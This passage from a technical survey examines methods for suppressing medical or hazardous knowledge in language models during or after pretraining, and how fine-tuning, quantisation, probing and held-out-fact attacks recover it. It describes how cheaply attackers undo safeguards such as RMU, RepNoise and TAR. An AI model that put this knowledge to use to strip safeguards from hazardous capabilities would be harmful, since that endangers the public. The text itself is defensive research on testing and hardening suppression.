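1. At every fiftieth step, draw a batch from the top 5% and take one gradient-ascent step on it, using $c$ times the current learning rate.
2. Draw a batch from the filtered corpus and take an ordinary training step.
3. Continue until the end of pretraining, with a separate optimiser memory for each kind of step.

Glarou and Jaggi set $c$ to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. Pretraining the largest model took about 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,260 suppression steps.

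Each suppression step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, so the method adds only about 2% to the total. The second optimiser memory raises memory use by about half with Adam-style optimisers, and by closer to a third with Muon, the optimiser used in the main experiments.

### Recovery cost at each size

To measure how much training each model needed to recover, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned it on biomedical articles from the PubMed database. They counted the tokens it took to bring the loss on other PubMed articles down to that of a model pretrained on the full corpus. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached that loss fastest and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

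They compared DETER with document filtering alone, token removal, and document filtering followed by RMU. RMU used as many medical tokens as the suppression steps had. The table gives the millions of PubMed tokens needed for recovery:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
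| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

DETER models needed the most fine-tuning to recover at every size, and their lead grew with model size. The ratios are less precise than their two decimal places suggest, because each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens and the largest filtered model recovered in only two or three steps, compared with about 51 for the DETER model. The ratio would be about 25 with two steps and 17 with three. For the last row, Glarou and Jaggi also lowered $c$ and raised the share of tokens removed by token filtering to keep general performance comparable, so the change in that row doesn't reflect size alone.

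The next table gives the largest models' losses before fine-tuning, relative to the model pretrained on the full corpus. The last three columns give the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
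| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

RMU made the model worse at medical questions than DETER did, but an attacker could undo RMU with about a fourteenth of the tokens needed to undo DETER. A high loss at release is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens an attacker needs. DETER also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than RMU or token removal, but its selectivity depended on model size. In the smallest model, the loss on biology papers rose slightly more than the loss on PubMed, and the loss on biology questions rose by 1.01, compared with 0.59 in the largest model.

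Much of DETER's advantage seems to come from timing. Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent on a 521-million-parameter model after it had been pretrained on filtered data, using the same medical documents and a penalty for changing its other predictions. Recovery took 1.06 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times when the ascent steps came during pretraining.

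Rathi and Radford found RMU easier to undo than document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found it slightly harder, but they applied RMU on top of filtering, so their RMU model started with filtering's protection. Token removal also had a larger advantage over document filtering in Rathi and Radford's tests, perhaps because their largest model was bigger and their document filter missed more medical text.

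### What an attacker has to spend

All of these models recovered, and restoring each one took little compute. Undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.010% of the number used in pretraining. That would take about 40 seconds on one H100, a common data-centre chip, at the hardware speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume and with the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Searching for a good learning rate would take longer, but still very little time.

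Whether protection grows with model size depends on how it is measured. From the smallest DETER model to the largest, the number of tokens needed to overcome it rose more than fivefold, but the number of pretraining tokens rose ninefold, so the tokens needed as a share of pretraining fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. Rathi and Radford saw a similar fall for filtered models, while Maiwald and colleagues found a rising share for proteins. The two trends don't necessarily conflict, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, whereas the language-model studies trained larger models on more.

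Matching the PubMed loss also did not restore medical ability in full. The table shows the loss on medical questions for the models with 521 million parameters, again relative to the model pretrained on the full corpus:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | When PubMed loss matches |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token removal | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
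| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

Fine-tuning the filtered model to this point didn't improve its answers. The model had presumably learned the vocabulary and style of biomedical articles but few of the facts that the questions test. An attacker who wants those facts would need more tokens than the headline figures, whichever method the developer used.

Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models until it had used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining, or about 16 million for the largest. At the end, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the filtered ones, but no better protected than the token-removal models. So DETER has a large advantage over token removal on PubMed loss and early in the attack on medical questions, but a longer attack can eliminate the advantage on medical questions.

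This helps explain why filtering looks so much stronger in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood an attack of up to 305 million tokens, than in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, where 0.10 million tokens were enough to defeat it. *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to specific questions, and accuracy on those can take much longer to recover than average loss on a kind of text. Its models were also larger and had seen far more data. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, a share similar to that of the longer attack on DETER.

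The evidence for DETER has several other gaps. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so their three fine-tuning runs show how much recovery varies between fine-tuning runs but not between pretraining runs. They tested only one subject, medicine, in models with at most 1.03 billion parameters, and the results may differ for weapons biology or hacking. They also didn't try many kinds of attack, or compare DETER with methods that confine a subject to parameters the developer can delete.

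### Why plain ascent may have worked best

Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with the truncated, maximum-entropy, self-distillation and weaker-teacher losses described earlier, and with a loss that pulls the 5,000 largest logits towards the average. At 113 million parameters, ascent made the subject hardest to recover for a given rise in general loss. The advantage seemed to persist when they tried the best losses at 224 million. This is surprising because gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model.

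They suggest that ascent and ordinary pretraining complement each other. Ascent makes the medical text less likely without specifying what should replace it, while the ordinary steps keep teaching the model to predict other text well. The other losses specify more about what the model should predict on medical text, which may do more harm than good.

Two smaller experiments are consistent with this idea. In a version that used an early checkpoint as the teacher, Glarou and Jaggi added a retain loss to the suppression steps. The recovery cost barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.43 times filtering, apparently because the ordinary steps were already protecting the retained data. In the other experiment, a suppression step every 50 steps gave a recovery cost of 3.05 times filtering, while weaker steps every 20 gave 2.77. The longer gap between suppression steps may have helped, but the strength of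 the steps also changed.

Neither experiment tests the explanation directly. A better test would vary the amount of ordinary training between suppression steps for several losses and check whether ascent benefits more than the others. The comparison of losses was also uneven. At 113 million parameters, ascent was tried at four strengths, most alternatives at two, and two alternatives at only one. Each result came from a single fine-tuning run.

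The optimiser may also have influenced the ranking. These runs used AdamW, which scales updates up when gradients shrink and down when they grow. This partly offsets the shrinking gradients of a bounded loss, and it limits the size of ascent steps as their gradients grow.

When distillation used an untrained network as the teacher, recovering the subject took only 1.04 times as much effort as it did after filtering, compared with 1.42 times for a checkpoint from 5% of the way through pretraining. A teacher that has learned basic word patterns seems to add more protection than one that predicts nothing useful.

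### Separate optimiser memories

When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, separating the two objectives' optimiser memories helped little and sometimes did harm. In pretraining it mattered a great deal. The table gives losses relative to a model pretrained on the full corpus, and recovery cost relative to filtering:

| Optimiser and size | Memory | Biology papers | PubMed articles | Recovery cost |
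|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113 million | Separate | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 times |
| | Shared | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 times |
| AdamW, 113 million | Separate | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 times |
| | Shared | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79 times |
| AdamW, 224 million | Separate | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 times |
| | Shared | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 times |

A shared memory made suppression look much stronger, but nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps. The shared memory also ruined the model's predictions on biology papers. A developer who monitored only general text would have missed this damage, because the loss there barely changed. With Muon, it differed by only 0.01 between the two versions.

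Separating momentum alone was not enough. When Glarou and Jaggi kept separate momentum but shared AdamW's record of gradient sizes, general performance collapsed.

### How strong and how broad to make suppression

Raising the strength $c$ initially slows recovery with little increase in the loss on general text. Beyond a certain point, that loss rises quickly and recovery hardly slows any further. Larger models reached slower recovery before this point, and their loss on general text rose less for the same protection. Since the best strength changes with model size, a developer can't simply copy it from a small trial run.

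Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing only the medical tokens in each document. With Muon at 113 million parameters, two versions of this had recovery costs 2.43 and 2.94 times that of filtering, compared with 3.05 times for suppressing whole documents. The version with the lower recovery cost also damaged biology less relative to medicine, but the other had almost the same balance as suppressing whole documents. About 70% of the tokens in the suppression documents were medical, which limited how much difference the choice of tokens could make. It might matter more with a broader set of documents that included more biology.

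DETER can also work without filtering. At 113 million parameters, ascent steps slowed recovery even when ordinary training used the full corpus, but the trade-off with general loss was much worse than with filtering. Ordinary steps were then teaching the model the medicine that ascent steps were meant to remove. Glarou and Jaggi suspect this would be a bigger problem in larger models, which may have enough capacity to learn the medical text and still satisfy the suppression objective. They have not tested this, or whether adding suppression to token filtering would combine the strengths of both.

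Choosing documents for suppression is a different problem from choosing documents to filter. The documents with the highest medical scores may not be the most useful for suppression, and they may all come from a few branches of medicine. The effect of suppression also has to spread beyond the chosen documents to counteract what the model learns from medical text the classifier missed.

### When to start

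Glarou and Jaggi tested suppression that began at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, and 60% of the way through. They shortened the interval for later starts so that every run had the same number of suppression steps, and adjusted the strength to give similar general loss. Each cell gives the recovery cost relative to filtering, then the rise in loss on biology questions:

| Parameters | From the start | After 20% | After 60% |
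|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 times, +1.01 | 3.01 times, +0.90 | 3.67 times, +1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.07 times, +0.73 | 6.11 times, +0.72 | 6.78 times, +0.96 |
| 521 million | 13.53 times, +0.70 | Not tested | 16.01 times, +1.02 |

Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave the slowest recovery at every model size, but it also did the most damage to biology performance. At 521 million parameters, when suppression started immediately, recovery took about 85% as long as with the 60% start, and the damage was noticeably smaller. The shorter interval doesn't explain why suppression that started late was harder to undo, because using that interval from the beginning made suppression easier to undo in the smallest model.

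Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, models have not yet formed separate representations of medicine and other subjects, so gradient ascent at that stage disrupts features that both need. Larger models may separate the subjects sooner and so benefit from earlier suppression. This explanation fits the evidence from Wybitul and colleagues that entangled representations cause collateral damage, but nobody has measured the representations in DETER models during training. Starting late also concentrates more of the suppression near the end of training, which leaves less ordinary training to undo it.

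Filtering, by contrast, should begin early. When Rathi and Radford started masking medical tokens only 40% of the way through pretraining, filtering was about ten times less effective, since by then the model had already learned a good deal of medicine. The DETER results are consistent with this, because Glarou and Jaggi filtered the corpus from the first step in all of these runs and delayed only the ascent.

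Timing has different effects when the aim is to change behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text that contained no harmful material. At a chosen point they added examples of refusals, harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers and, in some runs, passages with markers that flagged harmful content.

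With ordinary text generation, models that began this training after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the least likely to comply with harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But with a search procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to a harm marker, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

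Sam and colleagues measured whether a model would comply with a harmful request, not whether it knew enough to help. Before chat training, the models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and poorly for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing particular facts. The timing results are harder to interpret than DETER's because an earlier start gave the model more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this data did not consistently make models safer, so the amount alone cannot explain the pattern.

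## Testing whether the suppressed ability comes back

The recovery figures in the previous section depend on the test as well as the model. For example, DETER's figure of 2.09 million tokens is the amount needed to reach one loss threshold on one kind of medical text. A developer needs several tests to know what suppression has achieved, because a model can pass one and fail another.

### A series of tests

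It makes sense to start with the cheapest measurements:

1. Measure the model's output on protected data, on retained data, and on retained data that closely resembles the protected data.
2. Probe the model for information that its output doesn't show.
3. Train the model further on unrelated data and measure its output again.
4. Do the same with retained data.
5. Do the same with some of the protected data, and test on the rest.
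6. Repeat the further training on a model that never learned the protected material.

Each round of training should start from a fresh copy of the suppressed model, so that the effects don't mix.

Testing only a model's outputs can greatly underestimate how much of a suppressed ability is recoverable. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that originally scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, lowered the score to 26% with little harm to the model's other abilities. The best of five prompt-only attacks raised it to 28%, while the best of six attacks that changed the weights or internal activations raised it to 66%.

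A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from a model's internal representations. If it succeeds, the information is there, but a failed probe is only weak evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger report that probes have low accuracy on models suppressed with RMU, even though the right prompts can still draw the knowledge out. *OpenUnlearning* tried probing as a stress test, and the probed models scored badly on every measure and showed no clear pattern.

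Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look at the weights instead. For each weight they compute $F_i(C)$, the average squared gradient of the loss on a body of text $C$, and measure how much suppression changed it:

$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after suppression. In one Llama model, RMU changed this quantity by 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on neighbouring text the model should retain, and 0.2% on general text. Three of the twelve methods Ataee and Triantafillou tested changed it by less than 1% on all three kinds of text. The measure shows where a method has altered the model, but they stress that even a large change doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

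Further training is a stronger test than prompting. Che and colleagues compared two fine-tuning attacks with the prompt attacks on 65 suppressed models. The better fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of them. On 60 of the models, it did at least as well as attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract, which makes it useful even for models that stay on a company's servers.

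### Recovering or learning afresh

If a suppressed model improves after training on protected data, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material from that data. A model that never learned the material has nothing to recover, so its improvement shows how much the training teaches. If the suppressed model improves much faster than the model that never learned the material, it probably still had some of the knowledge.

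*Source-Free Class Relearning* shows how much this comparison matters. Its test tries to restore a forgotten image category without any images at all:

1. Generate random vectors of the kind that the classifier's last layer receives as input.
2. See which retained category the last layer assigns to each vector, and with what confidence.
3. Keep the labels of the most confident vectors, and relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten category.
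4. Retrain only the last layer on these vectors.

The least confident vectors lie near the boundaries between categories, where a trace of the forgotten one may remain. These are the results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten experiments that each removed one category:

| Network | Accuracy on the forgotten category before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 33% |
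| SCRUB | 0% | 33% |
| Bad Teacher | 1% | 96% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95% |

The retrained reference, which never saw the category, does just as well as SCRUB, so SCRUB's 33% is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Features learned from other animals and vehicles can evidently separate a new category too. Bad Teacher, which copies an untrained network's predictions on the forgotten images, and DELETE, a newer method, left far more to recover. The test can also miss recoverable knowledge. When DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 categories at once, the test's recovery score was zero, but with ten categories it was 0.28 out of 1. The researchers consider the test less reliable when it covers several categories.

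A suppressed model can also improve more slowly than a reference model retrained without the data. The *UNO* experiments gave image generators 50 training updates on 20 examples of what they had forgotten. The researchers then divided the rise in forgotten images in each model's output by the rise for the reference. The ratio was at most about 0.3 for MNIST digits and between 1.3 and 1.5 for one attribute of celebrity faces. A ratio below 1 means that the suppressed model's weights are harder to train toward producing the forgotten images, at least with those settings, not that it knows less than a model that never saw the data.

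A made-up example shows how recovery curves can separate models with the same score. Two suppressed models both get 25% on four-option questions, as they would by guessing, and the original model got 65%. A tester fine-tunes both on the protected material, along with a reference that never learned it:

| Fine-tuning steps | Model A | Model B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
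| 10 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| 50 | 61% | 29% | 30% |
| 200 | 63% | 38% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 52% | 53% |

If the threshold for recovery is 50%, Model A reaches it between 10 and 50 steps, while Model B and the reference both take between 200 and 1,000. Model A must have kept much of the knowledge, but Model B shows no sign of having kept any.

The budget and the threshold both affect what a tester concludes. After 50 steps, Model A is 31 points ahead of the reference, but after 1,000 it is only 11 points ahead, because the reference has learned much of the material by then. A tester who reported only the last row might say that both models had recovered. With a threshold of 60%, Model B would appear in the same row to have resisted the attack, although it had learned the material about as fast as any model would.

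### Training on some facts and testing on others

The comparison would be cleaner if the fine-tuning could not teach the answers, because the reference would then stay near 25% for any number of steps. Deeb and Roger designed such a test in 2024. They split a set of facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, so that nobody could infer the facts in one group from those in the other. After suppressing both groups, they fine-tuned the model on $T$ and tested it on $V$. If training on the dates of some events brings back the dates of others, the model must have retained them through the suppression.

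In this setting, a developer wants the suppression method $U$ that leaves the lowest accuracy on $V$ after the best possible attack:

$$\min_U \max_{\text{attack}} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy on } V \text{ after an attack that uses } U(\theta) \text{ and } T\big]$$

Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- Years has major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU is a general-knowledge exam. They grouped its subjects into ten categories that share little information and suppressed five of them.
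- WMDP-Deduped is a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, without those that test skills or rely on the same information as other questions.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. The model couldn't have known these, so they first taught it the dates by fine-tuning.

In each run, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts, and the test covered 157 others. The suppression step used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by blocking one format.

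They tested three methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They adjusted the strength of each so that retained accuracy fell by no more than 5%. They then defined

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the suppressed model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

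On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, but guessing alone gives a rate above zero. If the original model scores 65%, a model that has lost all the facts still scores 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% then corresponds to a score of 57%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

On Years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that retained accuracy fell to 25%, but the model still recovered much of its accuracy on the held-out dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore doesn't explain the failure.

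To check the design, they took a model that had never learned any of the random birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%. With 157 questions, scores from guessing have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and choosing the best of several attempts raises the result, so 31.2% is consistent with having learned nothing about $V$.

On Random Birthdays, where the facts were taught by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. TOFU also relies on facts taught by fine-tuning, so a good score on it may overstate how well a method removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

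They also tried to make their own test fail. Training on $T$ might only undo a general suppression of birthdays, so they built a model in which only some people's birthdays were suppressed. They taught it all the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the rest. Training on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the other suppressed birthdays to 83%.

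A model can pass this test without having lost the information. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering one might not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why held-out facts come back together. They broke a model's internal representations into principal components and found that suppression mostly changed the few with the largest variance, which many facts share. Further training often reversed more than 90% of the change in these components. In a simplified model of training, the share that comes back in a component with variance $\sigma_k^2$ after $t$ steps is about

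$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 t}$$

for some constant $c$. By the time a component has recovered 90% of its change, another with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only about 2%.

### What later methods score

The 88% figure describes methods from 2024 and earlier, and some newer methods do much better on the same test design. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed KUnBR in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. It puts partly suppressed layers back into the original network and suppresses them again there. Xiao and colleagues tested methods that avoid changing the components that many inputs share. The table gives accuracy on Years. The original models scored 63.2% in Guo and Wen's paper and 68.4% in Xiao's.

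| Paper | Method | After suppression | After training on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Ascent with retained data | 25.9% | 68.3% |
| | RMU | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| | NPO | 26.5% | 67.7% |
| | KUnBR | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| | RMU, avoiding shared components | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| | MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| | MLP Breaking, avoiding shared components | 25.9% | 30.9% |

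MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. When it avoided the shared components, it also worked well on hazardous knowledge, where accuracy after the attack was 31.6% for cybersecurity and 26.4% for biology, compared with 57.6% and 64.0% for the original model. MMLU accuracy, which measures general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. The best version of RMU on Years lowered it further, to 57.2%.

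Models suppressed with three of the older methods in the table ended with higher scores than the original model. Training on $T$ also teaches a model to handle the question format, so the recovery rate compares the suppressed model with an original model given the same training.

Both papers also report how much accuracy rose after the attack, but this can be misleading on its own. On Random Birthdays, accuracy rose 7.0 points for both NPO and KUnBR. NPO went from 71.3% to 78.3%, so it had suppressed little of the ability before the attack, while KUnBR went from 36.9% to 43.9%.

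Results on that dataset also conflict. Deeb and Roger found the birthdays hard to recover after gradient ascent, but in Guo and colleagues' tests, accuracy after ascent alone rose from 23.5% to 87.2%. The two groups may have used different suppression strengths or attack settings, so these results don't yet show that facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove.

The scores for the new methods come from the groups that developed those methods. They are good evidence that the methods improve on RMU, but a determined outsider might still find settings that recover more of the suppressed ability.

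### Recovery without the protected facts

Customers often fine-tune models for harmless purposes, which can accidentally weaken suppression. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where protected and retained data overlap, tested this by training suppressed models on several benign datasets. Every dataset partly reversed the suppression, and those that overlapped more with what the model was supposed to forget reversed more of it.

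Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks usually restores less of the suppressed ability than retraining on the suppressed subject. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found this when it compared relearning from the subject with fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment and logical relations between sentences. A developer should still test the effect of unrelated fine-tuning, because ordinary customers will do it. If accuracy on the suppressed subject rises sharply afterwards, that is also strong evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, as the circuit-broken models had.

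Quantisation can restore suppressed knowledge without any training. It reduces the memory a model needs by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, such as sixteen with four bits per weight. Suppose the values are 0.1 apart and suppression moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so quantisation erases the change. Methods that change the weights very little to preserve accuracy elsewhere may be the most vulnerable to this.

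The evidence that quantisation matters in practice is mixed. Che and colleagues, and Ataee and Triantafillou, both cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang), which found that quantisation could bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge. In the *OpenUnlearning* tests of four-bit models, scores showed no clear tendency to jump. Since the test takes little compute and many people run quantised models, it is worth doing for every release.

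### Facts that imply or overlap with others

A suppressed fact can also come back through reasoning. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that has unlearned that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model still gives Xavier Ross as both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can work out the missing fact from the rules of the paper's invented family tree.

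To suppress the fact properly, the model also has to forget enough of the others to block every such deduction. Wu and colleagues call a smallest set of facts that achieves this a minimal deep unlearning set. There can be several, and they measure a method by the one it covers best:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{S} \frac{|\text{facts forgotten} \cap S|}{|S|}$$

If the route through Xavier were the only one, a minimal set would contain the target fact and one of the two clues. A method that removed only the target would have 50% recall.

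One study tested four suppression methods on four language models, using a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. The methods could suppress a single target fact well, but they either left enough other facts to deduce it or made the model lose more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Results were better on larger models. Nobody has a complete list of rules for real subjects, so a tester can only check the deductions that someone has thought of.

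Facts can also affect each other without any logical connection. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study pairs of people, brands or other entities whose internal representations overlap, meaning that the cosine similarity of their adjusted representations reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. Removing one entity can damage what the model knows about the other. An attacker could therefore damage the model's knowledge of an entity that is protected from deletion by asking the provider to delete others that overlap with it. A provider who checks only the requested entities would see that the deletions worked and miss the damage.

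Repairing collateral damage can bring back the suppressed ability. Li and colleagues warn that simply restoring a damaged entity also tends to restore the ones the provider had to remove, because they share representations. Their repair method tries to avoid this. A developer who repairs collateral damage after suppression should therefore rerun the recovery tests on the repaired model.

### How attack settings change the verdict

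*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated published tests of two defences against fine-tuning. One of them, RepNoise, pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings, changed only the order of the training data, and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

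They found the same problem with TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In an updated version of their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), they confirmed that the order of the data mattered. In five runs with different orders, the loss stayed on a plateau for 500 steps, then varied much more between runs. They also found that a software library had been replacing users' random seeds with a default one, so a researcher could believe that several runs had used different data orders when they had all used the same one.

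Changing the training software, the fine-tuning settings or the wording of the test prompt could also alter the results. For RepNoise, Deeb and Roger had already found that a wide enough search over learning rates and training lengths could recover as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

A ranking of defences can depend on a single seed too. The researchers behind *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compared RepNoise with another defence, BECON, and then repeated two of the attacks with new seeds. Lower scores mean less harmful output:

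| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Different learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise looks better than BECON in both tests with the first seed, but worse with the other two. In the second test, RepNoise has a slightly lower average, but its worst score is 46.2, compared with 34.3 for BECON. The worst score matters more to the defender than the average, because someone who wants the harmful ability can run the attack several times and keep the best result.

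An attack that works only occasionally is easy to miss. If it succeeds in one run out of five, there is an 80% chance that a single run will miss it and a 51% chance that three runs will. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

An attack can also look weak because the tester stopped too soon or tried too few variations. Che and colleagues limited their fine-tuning attacks to 16 steps and 128 examples, which was enough to raise every method's WMDP-Bio score by at least eight points. One version with a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than ten points. But the TAR model's conversation score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1, and its writing was often not fluent, so its resistance is hard to count as a success.

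### What to report

A test result is only as informative as the description of the attack. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and makes no promise about other tools or longer attacks. A report on recovery should be as specific about the following:

- Seeds: the number of runs, and the result of each one as well as the average. The data order should differ between runs, and the tester should check that it really did.
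- Learning-rate search: how many rates the tester tried for each method, and how the best one was chosen. If the best rate was the highest or lowest in the range, the range was too narrow. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses three rates and three runs for each attack and reports the highest recovery during training, with separate tests for protected and benign data.
- Budget: the steps, examples and tokens in the attack, which weights it could change, and how closely its data resembled the test questions. The full recovery curve is better than the final score.
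- Threshold: the score that counts as recovery, which the tester should set in advance. The report should also give the scores expected from guessing, from the original model after the same training, and from a model that never learned the material.
- Retained accuracy: the results before suppression, after suppression and after the attack, including results on subjects close to the protected one. If an attack destroys retained accuracy as well, as labelled fine-tuning did with the CUTI-domain image classifier, low protected accuracy is weak evidence of resistance.

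## Making suppression harder to undo

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU target only a model's performance at release, and further training quickly reverses much of their effect. A developer who expects someone to fine-tune the model can prepare by training against simulated attacks, restricting what suppression may change, or keeping the protected knowledge in a part of the network that can later be deleted.

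### Training against simulated attacks

TAR does for language models roughly what SOPHON does for image classifiers. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, its developers used it to protect an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They first suppressed the hazardous knowledge with a method similar to RMU, which gives every token its own fixed random vector and trains the representations of hazardous text to line up with these vectors. They then repeated three steps 750 times:

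1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps. This simulated attack is the inner loop.
2. At several points during the attack, compute the gradient that would make the copy's predictions on another batch of hazardous text more uncertain.
3. Discard the copy and apply the average of these gradients to the model as it was before the attack, along with a gradient that protects retained data. This is one step of the outer loop.

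In symbols, the outer step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\lambda_f\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla L_f(\theta_k) + \lambda_r \nabla L_r(\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta_k$ is the copy at the $k$th of these points and $L_f$ is the negative entropy of its predictions. $L_r$ combines the ordinary loss on retained data with a penalty for changing the representations of that data. Applying the copies' gradients directly to the original is the same shortcut that SOPHON takes.

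The choice of $L_f$ matters a great deal. Maximising entropy kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. When the developers raised the attacker's cross-entropy instead, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps, but the loss was low again at later steps. Longer simulated attacks also gave longer protection, but they take a lot of compute. With 64 steps in each of 750 cycles, the developers ran 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

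They then attacked the finished models in 24 to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on the WMDP questions after these attacks, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions before them:

| Subject | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR | WMDP, original model | WMDP after attacks, RMU | WMDP after attacks, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
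| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
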